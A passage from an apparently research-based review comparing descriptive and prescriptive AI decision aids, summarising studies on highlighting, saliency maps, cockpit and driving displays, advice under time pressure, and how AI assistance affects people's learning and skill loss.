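Calling the agent accurate also needs qualification. In a technical test it scored 0.93 on a scale where random actions scored 0.12, but the test used a simulated person who mostly chose notes with similar wording, which is also what the agent looked for. Of the 20 real users, 17 said that at least one of its changes helped them find or filter notes. Neither result shows that the agent highlighted the clues needed to solve the case. Its training couldn't ensure this either, because it was rewarded whenever people ignored a note it had folded, even if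 that note contained the murderer's motive.

The outlines were the purest form of highlighting in the experiment, and most people ignored them. One participant said an outline drew attention at first, but they still had to read the note to see whether it was relevant. Colouring notes by topic may have been more useful because it helped people organise what they had already read. Tahmid, Lisle and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Benefits of Explicit and Semi-Automated Clusters for Immersive Sensemaking*, had more success with clusters based on how close together people had placed things. People preferred these to clusters they made by hand and worked faster with them, though manual clustering gave them more control. Syiem's agent learned nothing from a note's position unless the note was on a board, although several people arranged notes in the space around them.

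### Saliency maps and plausible stories

The highlights discussed so far marked things in the world. A saliency map describes a model's calculation, which makes it easier to misread. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels with the largest effects. The map shows where the model was sensitive, but not what it detected there.

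The viewer has to work out why the model responded to the highlighted area. If the bright patch on the heat image of room A covers a warm shape on the floor, the obvious explanation is that the model has recognised a person lying down. But it could be responding to a nearby radiator, or to a pattern that happened to appear in many of its training images of casualties. Kaur and colleagues argue that people tend to stop at the first explanation that seems plausible. A patch in a sensible place makes such an explanation very easy to find.

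Such a patch may prove little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is responding to a person. If it is, the patch covers the warm shape 90% of the time. If it is responding to something else, the patch still covers the shape 60% of the time, because the objects are close together and the patch is blurry. Seeing the patch on the shape then raises the chance that the model is responding to a person from 80% to only about 86% (0.72 ÷ 0.84).

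If the patch falls somewhere else, the chance drops to 50%. With these numbers, a viewer learns much more from a saliency map that looks wrong than from one that looks right, and seeing the patch where they expected it shouldn't make them certain. Similarly, a patch over the correct part of a lung in a chest X-ray could reflect the disease or a tube that doctors inserted to treat it.

Doctors seem to find explanations persuasive. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with significantly higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the seven, pathologists used a system that highlighted the areas that made its confidence in a prediction high or low. About 70% agreed that the explanations increased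 their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

Higher trust is only good if the model is reliable, and these ratings don't show whether doctors became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive, but they can also expose an error. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports an experiment in which people without medical training interpreted radiology reports with an AI's help. In some cases the person and the AI were both wrong at first, but the person switched to the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong one. An explanation may point people to evidence they interpret better than the model did. This seems more likely with a written report, which a reader can check word by word, than with a blurry patch on a scan that the viewer isn't trained to read.

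Leaving medical images unmarked isn't safe either. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that physicians miss findings in about 30% of abnormal chest X-rays, and reports that the physicians it studied were more accurate with AI assistance. A mark that occasionally misleads can still be worth having if it prevents enough of these misses.

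### Where highlighting worked

The clearest success for highlighting comes from a contact-tracing task. Monadjemi and colleagues followed their simulation with a test on people recruited online, who had up to ten minutes to find illness-related posts on a city map. The map showed 3,000 posts as dots, and a third of the posts were relevant. People hovered over a dot to read the post and bookmarked it if it mentioned symptoms. One group had no help. The other group saw the ten posts most likely to be relevant marked in orange, and this selection changed after every bookmark.

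| Measure | No suggestions | Suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts inspected per minute | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| Share of inspected posts that were relevant | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Relevant posts bookmarked | 53.9 | 73.4 |
| Different symptoms found | 16.1 | 15.6 |

People with suggestions inspected fewer posts but found about a third more relevant ones. On average, 79% of the suggested posts were relevant. The figures leave out nine of the 49 people in the suggestion group because they never bookmarked a suggested post. Leaving them out makes the suggestions look slightly better, although the researchers report that including these people doesn't change the conclusions. If those nine inspected relevant posts at the same rate as the group without help, the suggestion group's rate would fall from 0.63 to about 0.59, which is still a large improvement.

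Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, repeated the test with 392 people and added a harder version in which only about 9% of posts were relevant. Suggestions again helped people find more relevant posts, and this time also slightly more symptoms (a median of 16, compared with 14). In the harder version, the suggestions were less accurate but people used them somewhat more often. They still rejected nearly all of the bad suggestions, and only about 3% of those they accepted were irrelevant, compared with 1.5% in the easier version.

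They could do this because each post was short and its text settled the question. Someone who hovered over a bad suggestion saw that the message wasn't about illness and moved on, losing a few seconds. Students who followed a wrong arrow had to compare a complicated object with their memory of a picture. A person looking at a saliency map often can't check at all, because the image doesn't show what the model was responding to.

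The number of targets also matters. The first map had about a thousand relevant posts, so nobody could find them all in ten minutes, and missing an unmarked one made little difference. Missing the only surgical clip would be a serious failure. Each post was also relevant on its own, whereas a clue in the murder mystery might matter only in combination with another clue the person hadn't read yet.

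Even in the contact-tracing task, the dots only helped people collect sick people's posts. They still had to interpret what those posts had in common. *Balancing Trust and Over-Reliance in Visual Analytics*, Ottley's later presentation of this research, reports that people with AI assistance were no more likely to work out how the epidemic was spreading.

Another way to reduce the risk is to mark every candidate instead of only those the system selects. *Errors in visual search* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background, sometimes with a mark around every item. The marks reduced errors, apparently because people looked at items they would otherwise have skipped. Because every letter is marked, the marks can't steer people towards the wrong one. But the software still has to locate every candidate, and the person has to inspect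 them all, so this approach loses most of the time that a selective highlight would save.

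## Which is faster, and what does the speed cost?

Prescriptive displays are usually faster, but partly because people spend less time diagnosing the problem or checking the advice. A descriptive display can be as fast if the person can read it at a glance or has already been following the situation.

In the mine search, players took about two seconds longer per move with a heatmap than with arrows. The difference can be much larger when decisions are harder.

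### Instructions on a cockpit screen

Summers (1988), in *System Status Display Evaluation*, a study for NASA, tested 12 pilots who averaged 6,800 hours in commercial jets. Each pilot flew a series of nine-minute approaches in a DC-10 cockpit simulator, by hand, in moderate turbulence and without a working first officer. During each approach, the pilot also had to deal with three faults in the fuel or hydraulic systems.

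A screen always showed the state of the affected system. In half of the approaches, it also showed what to do. For example, an arrow pointed to a pump on a diagram of the fuel system, with the word "ON" next to it, and the arrow and word disappeared once the pilot switched on the pump. In the other half, pilots looked up the fault in a paper checklist. Some steps applied only under certain conditions, such as when the pressure stayed low, so pilots had to read the system's state to know which steps to follow.

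Dealing with a fault took twice as long with the paper checklist, and pilots made more mistakes:

| Outcome | Paper checklist | On-screen instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, following the procedure | 38% | 66% |
| Correct, but not following the procedure | 16% | 7% |
| Completed with errors along the way | 30% | 22% |
| Wrong or unfinished | 16% | 5% |

Pilots also responded to alerts sooner when the screen showed instructions. Summers thinks this was mainly because the coloured text drew attention to minor faults, which otherwise set off only a single chime and a message that was easy to miss.

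The checklist also gave instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between prescriptive and descriptive displays. Pilots spent much of the extra time finding the checklist, looking up the fault and reading the steps. The results show that instructions work better when they appear next to the controls they refer to and apply to the current fault. The results don't show how pilots would have done with the status screen alone.

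The speed seemed to have a drawback. Summers noticed that pilots responded to the on-screen instructions without diagnosing the fault, and treated the task as a game of clearing them from the screen. A pilot who does this may not know what to do if the instructions run out before the problem is solved. But Summers only observed this while running the experiment, and didn't measure how well pilots understood the faults. None of the listed faults came with wrong instructions either, so we can't tell how much harm the habit would do.

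### Taking back control of a car

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*, made a closer comparison in a driving simulator. Twenty-five people played Angry Birds on a tablet while an automated car drove at 110 km/h. When the car was 12 seconds from hitting a slow vehicle ahead, the seat vibrated to tell the driver to take over. A group of faster cars was approaching in the left lane. If these cars were 165 metres behind, about 15 seconds away, the driver could safely overtake first. If they were 50 metres behind, 4.5 seconds away, the driver had to brake and let them pass.

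Each driver tried four kinds of support, with six takeovers for each:

- **Vibration only:** The seat vibrated, and nothing appeared on the road.
- **Sphere:** A blue sphere also marked the slow vehicle.
- **Carpet:** A green carpet covered the left lane if it was free, or a red barrier ran between the lanes if it wasn't.
- **Arrow:** A green arrow pointed left for overtaking, or a red arrow pointed backwards for braking.

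The sphere is clearly descriptive and the arrow clearly prescriptive. The carpet describes which space is free, but the red barrier is close to an instruction not to change lanes.

None of the displays made drivers look up or grab the wheel sooner, probably because the vibration had already prompted them to. But when overtaking was safe, drivers changed lanes significantly faster with the arrow than with the sphere or the vibration alone, and significantly faster with the carpet than with the vibration alone. When they had to brake, they braked especially quickly and hard with the arrow. They also chose the right manoeuvre more often with the carpet or the arrow than with the sphere or the vibration alone.

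When overtaking was safe, the sphere was worse than no visual help because it led to more unnecessary braking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that drivers may have read it as a sign of danger. It also looked the same whether or not the left lane was free, so it couldn't help drivers choose between overtaking and braking. The carpet did show whether the lane was free, which was the fact the choice depended on. A description may therefore provide most of the arrow's benefit if it shows what the person needs to know to decide.

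In the braking situation, drivers with the arrow changed lanes sooner than those with the carpet. That may not be an advantage, since they were supposed to wait. The red barrier stayed up until the other cars had passed, while the red arrow disappeared once the driver had slowed enough.

The head-tracking results suggest a possible drawback of the arrow's speed. About 70 metres after the takeover request, or roughly two seconds, drivers in the braking situation were looking straight ahead more with the arrow than with the vibration alone. They may have felt less need to check the left lane, or may just have been looking at the arrow. The displays were always right in this experiment, so skipping the check did no harm, but it could cause a crash if the car's sensors missed an approaching vehicle.

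### Advice under time pressure

Time pressure makes people more likely to skip such checks. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and logical rules that determined which medicines would work. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

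The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so a participant who always followed it would score 0.70. Each recommendation came with a short reason that participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice.

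In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them had an overall countdown and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. (A further group, which saw a random mix of the three kinds of support, is left out of the table.)

| Support | Timer? | Average score | Seconds per alien | Matched the AI when its advice wasn't the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
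| Advice first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Own answer first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| No AI | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, showing the AI's advice before people answered, rather than after, made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or over-reliance. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per alien than those who answered first, with about the same accuracy, but they followed more of the AI's poor advice.

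Whether the extra speed is worthwhile depends on the job. At these average rates, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while someone who answered first would treat about 22 aliens and score about 17 points. But the person who saw the advice first would also lose more points to imperfect treatment, about 7.6 compared with 5.2. Advice first is better if patients are queuing and an untreated patient is as badly off as a wrongly treated one, but answering first could easily be better if a wrong medicine is much worse than a delay.

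With a timer, people were only three seconds faster with advice than with no AI, but their average score was 0.74 instead of 0.51. The main benefit of the advice was that people working quickly made far fewer mistakes.

The habit of rushing seemed to last. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After their first timed block, they stayed fast even without the timer. People who learn to use a display in emergencies might likewise make hasty decisions with it at quieter times, though the experiment covered only 20 minutes of work.

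Slowing people down may help most when they rely heavily on the AI and the problem is hard. Among the people who saw a random mix of support under time pressure, those who relied more on the AI scored about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test. Both arrangements were prescriptive, and the experiment included no descriptive display.

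### Explanations that shortened decisions

Adding descriptive information to advice gives people more to read, so it should slow them down. *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation, so its seemingly opposite result doesn't contradict this.

Twenty-eight people played a taxi driver in a city divided into 400 squares. On each turn, an AI predicted where passengers would request taxis and advised the driver where to go next. Everyone played 12 turns with each kind of explanation. The baseline explanation consisted of five saliency maps, each covering a different input. The ADESSE explanation combined three things:

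- a heatmap that compared demand with the number of available taxis
- an arrow in every square showing what the AI would advise from there, darker where the choice mattered more
- a short list of the facts that had most influenced the prediction for a chosen square

Decisions took about 27% less time with ADESSE than with the saliency maps, a significant difference. The averages were 38.8 and 52.8, presumably in seconds, although the paper gives no unit. Players also scored higher with ADESSE, 98 points compared with 90, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08), despite the abstract's claim of a higher reward.

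The experiment shows that one combined map is faster to use than five separate ones. It can't show that explanations make people faster than advice alone, because no group saw only the advice. The maps also differed in content, since the saliency maps described the AI's calculation while the heatmap described the city, which is what a taxi driver needs to know about.

Condensing information into one map can hide some of it. The heatmap's score for a square is 0.75 times the number of predicted requests per taxi, plus 0.25 times the ratio of its requests to the average square's. A square with six requests and three taxis, in a city where the average is two requests, scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. But the published formula gives a score of zero to any square without taxis, even if it has many requests. Such a square would be the same dark red as one where nobody wants a taxi. A driver might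 do very well there, but a player who saved time by relying on the colours would miss the opportunity.

### Supporting pilots before an emergency

Another way to save time is to help people before they need to decide. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, argue that a recommendation makes people reason backwards, starting from the AI's answer and looking for anything wrong with it. Many airlines train pilots to reason forwards, from the situation to a choice. In the training model, FOR-DEC, pilots go through the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits, then pause before they decide.

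Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on diversions, in which a flight has to land somewhere other than its destination. Thirty-two professional pilots used an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside it. The tablet showed nearby airports on a map and in a table, with their weather, runways, flight times and the fuel that would be left on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

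- **Plain table:** The tablet showed this information once an emergency began, without any AI.
- **Recommendations:** Once an emergency began, the AI ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red marks showed where an airport barely met a criterion or failed it, and pilots could edit the criteria.
- **Continuous support:** During normal flight, the AI already marked possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway. In an emergency it adjusted the marks. For example, it might highlight a 16-knot crosswind only after an engine failure. It never recommended an airport.
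- **Both:** Pilots had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Each pilot faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's suspected heart attack on the way from Tenerife to Munich, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing there. The researchers timed each decision from when the pilot opened the tablet's emergency view until they announced an airport.

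The table shows the time saved in the engine failure and a mistake that some pilots made when Hamburg closed.

| Version | Time saved compared with the plain table (engine failure) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic (Hamburg closure) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain table | – | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 s | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 99 s | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 119 s | 3 of 8 |

In the engine failure, continuous support saved an estimated 14 seconds more than recommendations, although the researchers had expected it to be slower. The differences between the three AI versions weren't significant, and each estimate has a margin of error of about 89 seconds. The experiment therefore didn't find recommendations to be faster, but it provides little evidence that they are slower.

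The heart attack was the most urgent case. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073). All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, so the extra speed didn't change the decision. Many pilots with both kinds of support had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the AI's recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with only the recommendation had to check it first. They were about as slow as pilots with the plain table, who mostly just looked at the nearest airport.

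When Hamburg closed, there was no hurry, and decision times hardly differed, but the choices did. The AI recommended Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and has good ground connections. Many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, which the AI didn't take into account. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering this traffic, significantly more than with the plain table. The two who did consider it were among the three in that group who had put the recommendations aside and thought of their own options.

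It is less clear that continuous support protected pilots from this mistake. Four of eight made it, and a rough test of the difference from six of eight gives a p-value of about 0.6. The AI's red highlighting may even have encouraged the mistake. It marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. With the plain table, pilots dismissed the same runways in a few words or didn't mention them, and seven of the eight chose Berlin.

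Continuous support also shifts some of the work to before the emergency. The timer started when the emergency did, so it didn't count the effort pilots spent studying airports beforehand. This shift still helps if pilots have time to spare in normal flight and none in an emergency. It helps less when the situation differs from the one they prepared for. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and had to look at the airports again because the aircraft had moved. Before Hamburg closed, they had mostly planned for an urgent landing, but the closure meant they needed an airport near their destination.

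Thirty of the 32 pilots said the system's greatest benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information, which even the plain table provided. Pilots now gather this information from several sources, and some airlines have them fill in a similar table by hand. One pilot worried that if the system also gave a recommendation, people would want to question it and decide for themselves, and "you'll probably need ages to figure it all out".

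### When a descriptive display is faster

A formula can express that worry. Let a be the time it takes to read an arrow, c the time it takes to check it, and v the share of arrows the person checks. A decision with arrows then takes a + vc on average. If reading a map and choosing takes time d, the map is faster when a + vc is greater than d.

As an invented example, suppose that in the four-room search the arrow takes 1 second to read, the map takes 6, and checking the arrow takes another 10. The map is then faster for anyone who checks more than half of the arrows. Someone who checks every arrow takes 11 seconds, nearly twice as long as with the map. If they had watched the map while the robot searched, they might need only 2 seconds to choose, and the map would be faster for anyone who checks more than one arrow in ten.

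An arrow's speed advantage therefore depends on how often people trust it without checking. Arrows suit frequent, low-stakes moves better than decisions that a professional has to justify and would check anyway. The earlier model of errors supports this, since unchecked arrows do best when the AI is very reliable.

Whether people can read a description at a glance depends a lot on its format. Summers also compared two versions of the status screen, a diagram of the fuel or hydraulic system and a written list with the same information. Pilots took 1.3 times as long to deal with a fault when they used the list. Several said they had to read the words and relate them to what they knew of the system, whereas the diagram made the system's state obvious.

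The diagram cut the time by 13% when pilots used the paper checklist and by 43% when it also showed the instructions on the screen, although the difference between these reductions wasn't significant. A good picture can speed up both kinds of display, so a difference in speed between a clear arrow and a cluttered map may be due more to the drawing than to the advice.

A description can also save time by showing people where they don't need to look. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Lindvall and colleagues that takes pathologists through the parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without giving a verdict on any of them. The designers set a low threshold for marking an area, so that the system would miss as few tumours as possible. Pathologists who find nothing in the marked areas can stop searching, fairly confident that the rest of the image is clear. The low threshold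 also gives them more false alarms to check.

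## Which helps people learn the task?

People seem to learn more when an AI gives them information to work with than when it gives them the answer. But they can also learn from a recommendation if it comes with the right explanation, and a display that gives no advice can still keep them from practising a skill by doing part of the task for them.

People might learn more from a descriptive display because they practise part of the task each time they interpret it, while a prescriptive display gives them the answer and lets them skip that practice. Testing this requires taking the aid away, because performance with the aid combines what people have learned with what the AI contributes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48%. On a later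 exam without AI, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had the tutor.

### Facts without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested the idea with questions about food. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre). Each question depended on one fact, such as "avocados are a significant source of fat", and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second sometimes came with help from a simulated AI, and the third measured what they had learned.

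Three experiments each tested a different kind of help:

- **Recommendation and explanation:** The AI named a meal and gave the relevant fact.
- **Own answer first:** People chose a meal, then saw the AI's recommendation and the fact, and could change their answer.
- **Explanation only:** The AI gave the fact but didn't name a meal.

For comparison, everyone also answered some questions without AI. After some of these, they found out only whether they were right, and after others they also saw the fact. The table shows the average share of the possible improvement that people achieved. For example, someone who went from 50% to 67% correct would score 0.34.

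| Kind of help | People | Improvement with the AI | Learning from the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus the fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but only the explanation on its own taught them significantly more than hearing whether they were right. A repeat of the third experiment with about 300 new people gave the same result.

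The comparison between the kinds of help is indirect, because different people took part in each experiment. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid. Payment probably doesn't explain the difference, since everyone in the repeat was a volunteer. The green arrows on the screen might explain some of it, because they pointed to the recommended meal in the first experiment and to the explanation in the third.

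The result for "own answer first" does not fit the hypothesis well. People in this condition practised choosing before they saw the AI's answer, but still learned much less than people did when the same fact was shown as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback more carefully than optional advice, or may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without thinking about the explanation. Attempting the task first may not be enough if people then ignore information that would improve their next attempt.

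The test took a median of six minutes, and the AI was always right. The explanations also stated general facts that people could reuse for other meals. The shaded map in the four-room search shows where one casualty might be, so people learn nothing from it about the next building, though using it could still give them practice at planning a search. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reusable facts help people learn than that descriptive displays do in general.

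An older navigation study by Dey and colleagues, which Gajos and Mamykina cite, compared displays more directly. Two designs showed people their location on a map, and one also showed arrows for the turns. People found their way equally well with both, but learned significantly more without the arrows.

### A recommendation that also teaches

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found a prescriptive display that teaches people the task even though it names the answer. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

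A standard explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice, which for Natalie is pilates. A contrastive explanation compares that choice with one the person was likely to make. To produce it, the researchers trained a model on other people's unaided choices, and it predicted that many people would pick resistance training. The system then identified how the two exercises differed, and a language model wrote that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

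The 628 participants answered five questions without AI, then 14 with one of the kinds of support below, then five more without AI. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The final scores are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Support | Final score without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Standard explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
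| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Own choice first, then a contrast with it | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the AI's recommendation contrasted with the choice they were predicted to make learned significantly more than those who saw standard explanations, and were about as accurate while they had the AI (56% and 58%). A recommendation can therefore teach when the explanation addresses a mistake the person might have made. The evidence that predicting the mistake matters is weaker, because the advantage over a contrast with a random exercise was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Some of the learning may come from comparing any two reasonable options.

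None of the groups saw the information without a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether a descriptive version would have taught more. The comparisons with the group without AI may also be slightly too favourable to the groups with AI, because Buçinca and colleagues describe excluding people who scored below 20% only from the groups with AI.

People learned about exercise from the contrast, but they didn't get better at rejecting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, the alternative it showed was wrong too, so comparing the two couldn't lead anyone to the right answer. How competent people felt also didn't correlate with how much they had learned.

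### Buying hints for logic puzzles

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people decide how much help to take. Participants solved puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. They had two attempts at each puzzle and then saw the solution. They played for about eight minutes without AI, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask an AI for help, and then for another round without AI.

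The AI offered only prescriptive help, revealing the correct position of one randomly chosen object per request. Players earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request. Of the 124 players, 42 had no AI, 39 had the AI with the 0.18-point deduction and 43 had it with the 0.1-point deduction.

| Measure | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
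| Average requests per player | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain from first round to last (correct objects per minute) | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Time per puzzle in the last round | 92 s | 87 s | 112 s |

In the last round, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that previously had cheap help was significantly slower than the other two. The differences in requests and overall gains point the same way, but the evidence for them is weak because they pass only a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10). Judging from the published numbers, 33 of the 82 players with access to help never asked for it.

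Wu and colleagues also measured how much of their time players spent working alone before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. An extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last round.

This fits the idea that practice matters more than avoiding AI, but players chose when to ask for help, and those who waited longer may have been more motivated. The estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and it becomes indistinguishable once the analysis accounts for the price of help. The slower times after cheap help are better evidence, because the researchers assigned prices at random. The experiment didn't include descriptive help, such as highlighting the most useful clue, so it can't show whether such help would have preserved more practice.

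### What programmers asked for

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored significantly lower, by 4.15 points out of 27 (about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%). They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

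The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check the code and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
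| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts were using the AI descriptively, and people who had it write everything were using it prescriptively. The first group scored much higher and took only two and a half minutes longer. But the two people with the highest average also had the AI write their code, then asked about it until they understood it. As with the contrastive explanations, receiving the answer didn't stop them from learning.

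These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better or more curious programmers may have asked better questions. Only the overall comparison between people with and without AI was randomised.

Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and the gap in quiz scores was largest for questions about finding errors. Effort alone didn't seem to help, since people who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it. Users do even less with newer coding agents than with a chat assistant, so they may end up understanding even less.

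### People who skip the effort, and beginners who can't start

People may not think through a decision just because a display gives them the chance. In the nutrition experiments, people who enjoy demanding mental work learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26). The two groups didn't differ significantly when they received ordinary feedback. In the exercise experiment, the contrast with the predicted choice worked better for people who are open to views that conflict with their own (52% on the final test, compared with 42%).

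People may also get the answer elsewhere. In an early pilot of the programming experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. A descriptive display is unlikely to preserve much practice if people can easily get the answer from a chatbot.

Beginners, however, may not know what a bare display means. In the emergency-call experiment, for example, non-experts largely ignored the AI's flags. The people who learned from descriptive help in these studies got more than a bare display, such as a fact about avocados or an answer to a question about code.

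Beginners can instead do the task themselves and get feedback afterwards. The puzzle players who never used AI saw the solution after every puzzle, and their speed rose from 2.0 to 3.9 correct objects per minute. AI can also give the feedback. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

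### Why short experiments may mislead

The nutrition, exercise, puzzle and programming experiments each took about an hour or less. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how early results could differ from later ones. In the model, a person's skill, measured from 0 to 1, grows when they do tasks themselves and fades when they hand tasks to an AI.

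If the person hands over a constant share p of tasks, their skill settles at (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the strength of fading relative to learning. With Δ = 2, skill settles at 0.82 if they hand over a tenth of the tasks and at 0.33 if they hand over half.

The result is more extreme if people hand over more tasks whenever the AI does better than they do. They end up either fully skilled and working alone, or unskilled and handing over everything. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the person starts at the same level, and Δ is still 2, the tipping point between these outcomes is handing over a third of tasks. The tipping point is lower for someone who starts with less skill. While people are losing skill, their results can look better than they would without AI, and a more capable AI makes this period last longer.

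The model isn't fitted to data, and it describes handing over a whole task, which is more drastic than following an arrow. The model also assumes that practice eventually makes people better than the AI. If the AI is better than any person will become, lost skill matters mainly when someone has to check the AI's work or manage without it.

### Can skills fade when an aid only marks things?

Evidence from colonoscopy covers months instead of minutes. Doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and an AI can draw a box around anything that looks like one. This is a descriptive display because the box comes with no advice.

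In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after, when the doctors used it for some patients but not others. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these unaided examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

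The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so something else may explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced (Science Media Centre España, 2025). Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar aid. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

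| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant lasting gain or loss in either group. But the less experienced doctors had gained an average of 17 months of colonoscopy experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

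The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors work without the aid again. They also cite research in which doctors moved their eyes less with the aid, which could explain a loss if the habit carried over to examinations without it.

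Doctors still judge whether a marked spot is a growth, but the box does much of the searching for them. If they lose a skill, it is likely to be searching. We can expect a descriptive display to preserve people's skill only in the parts of the task they still do themselves, so a designer who wants to protect a skill needs to know which step the display takes over.

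## How does the choice affect trust, autonomy and responsibility?

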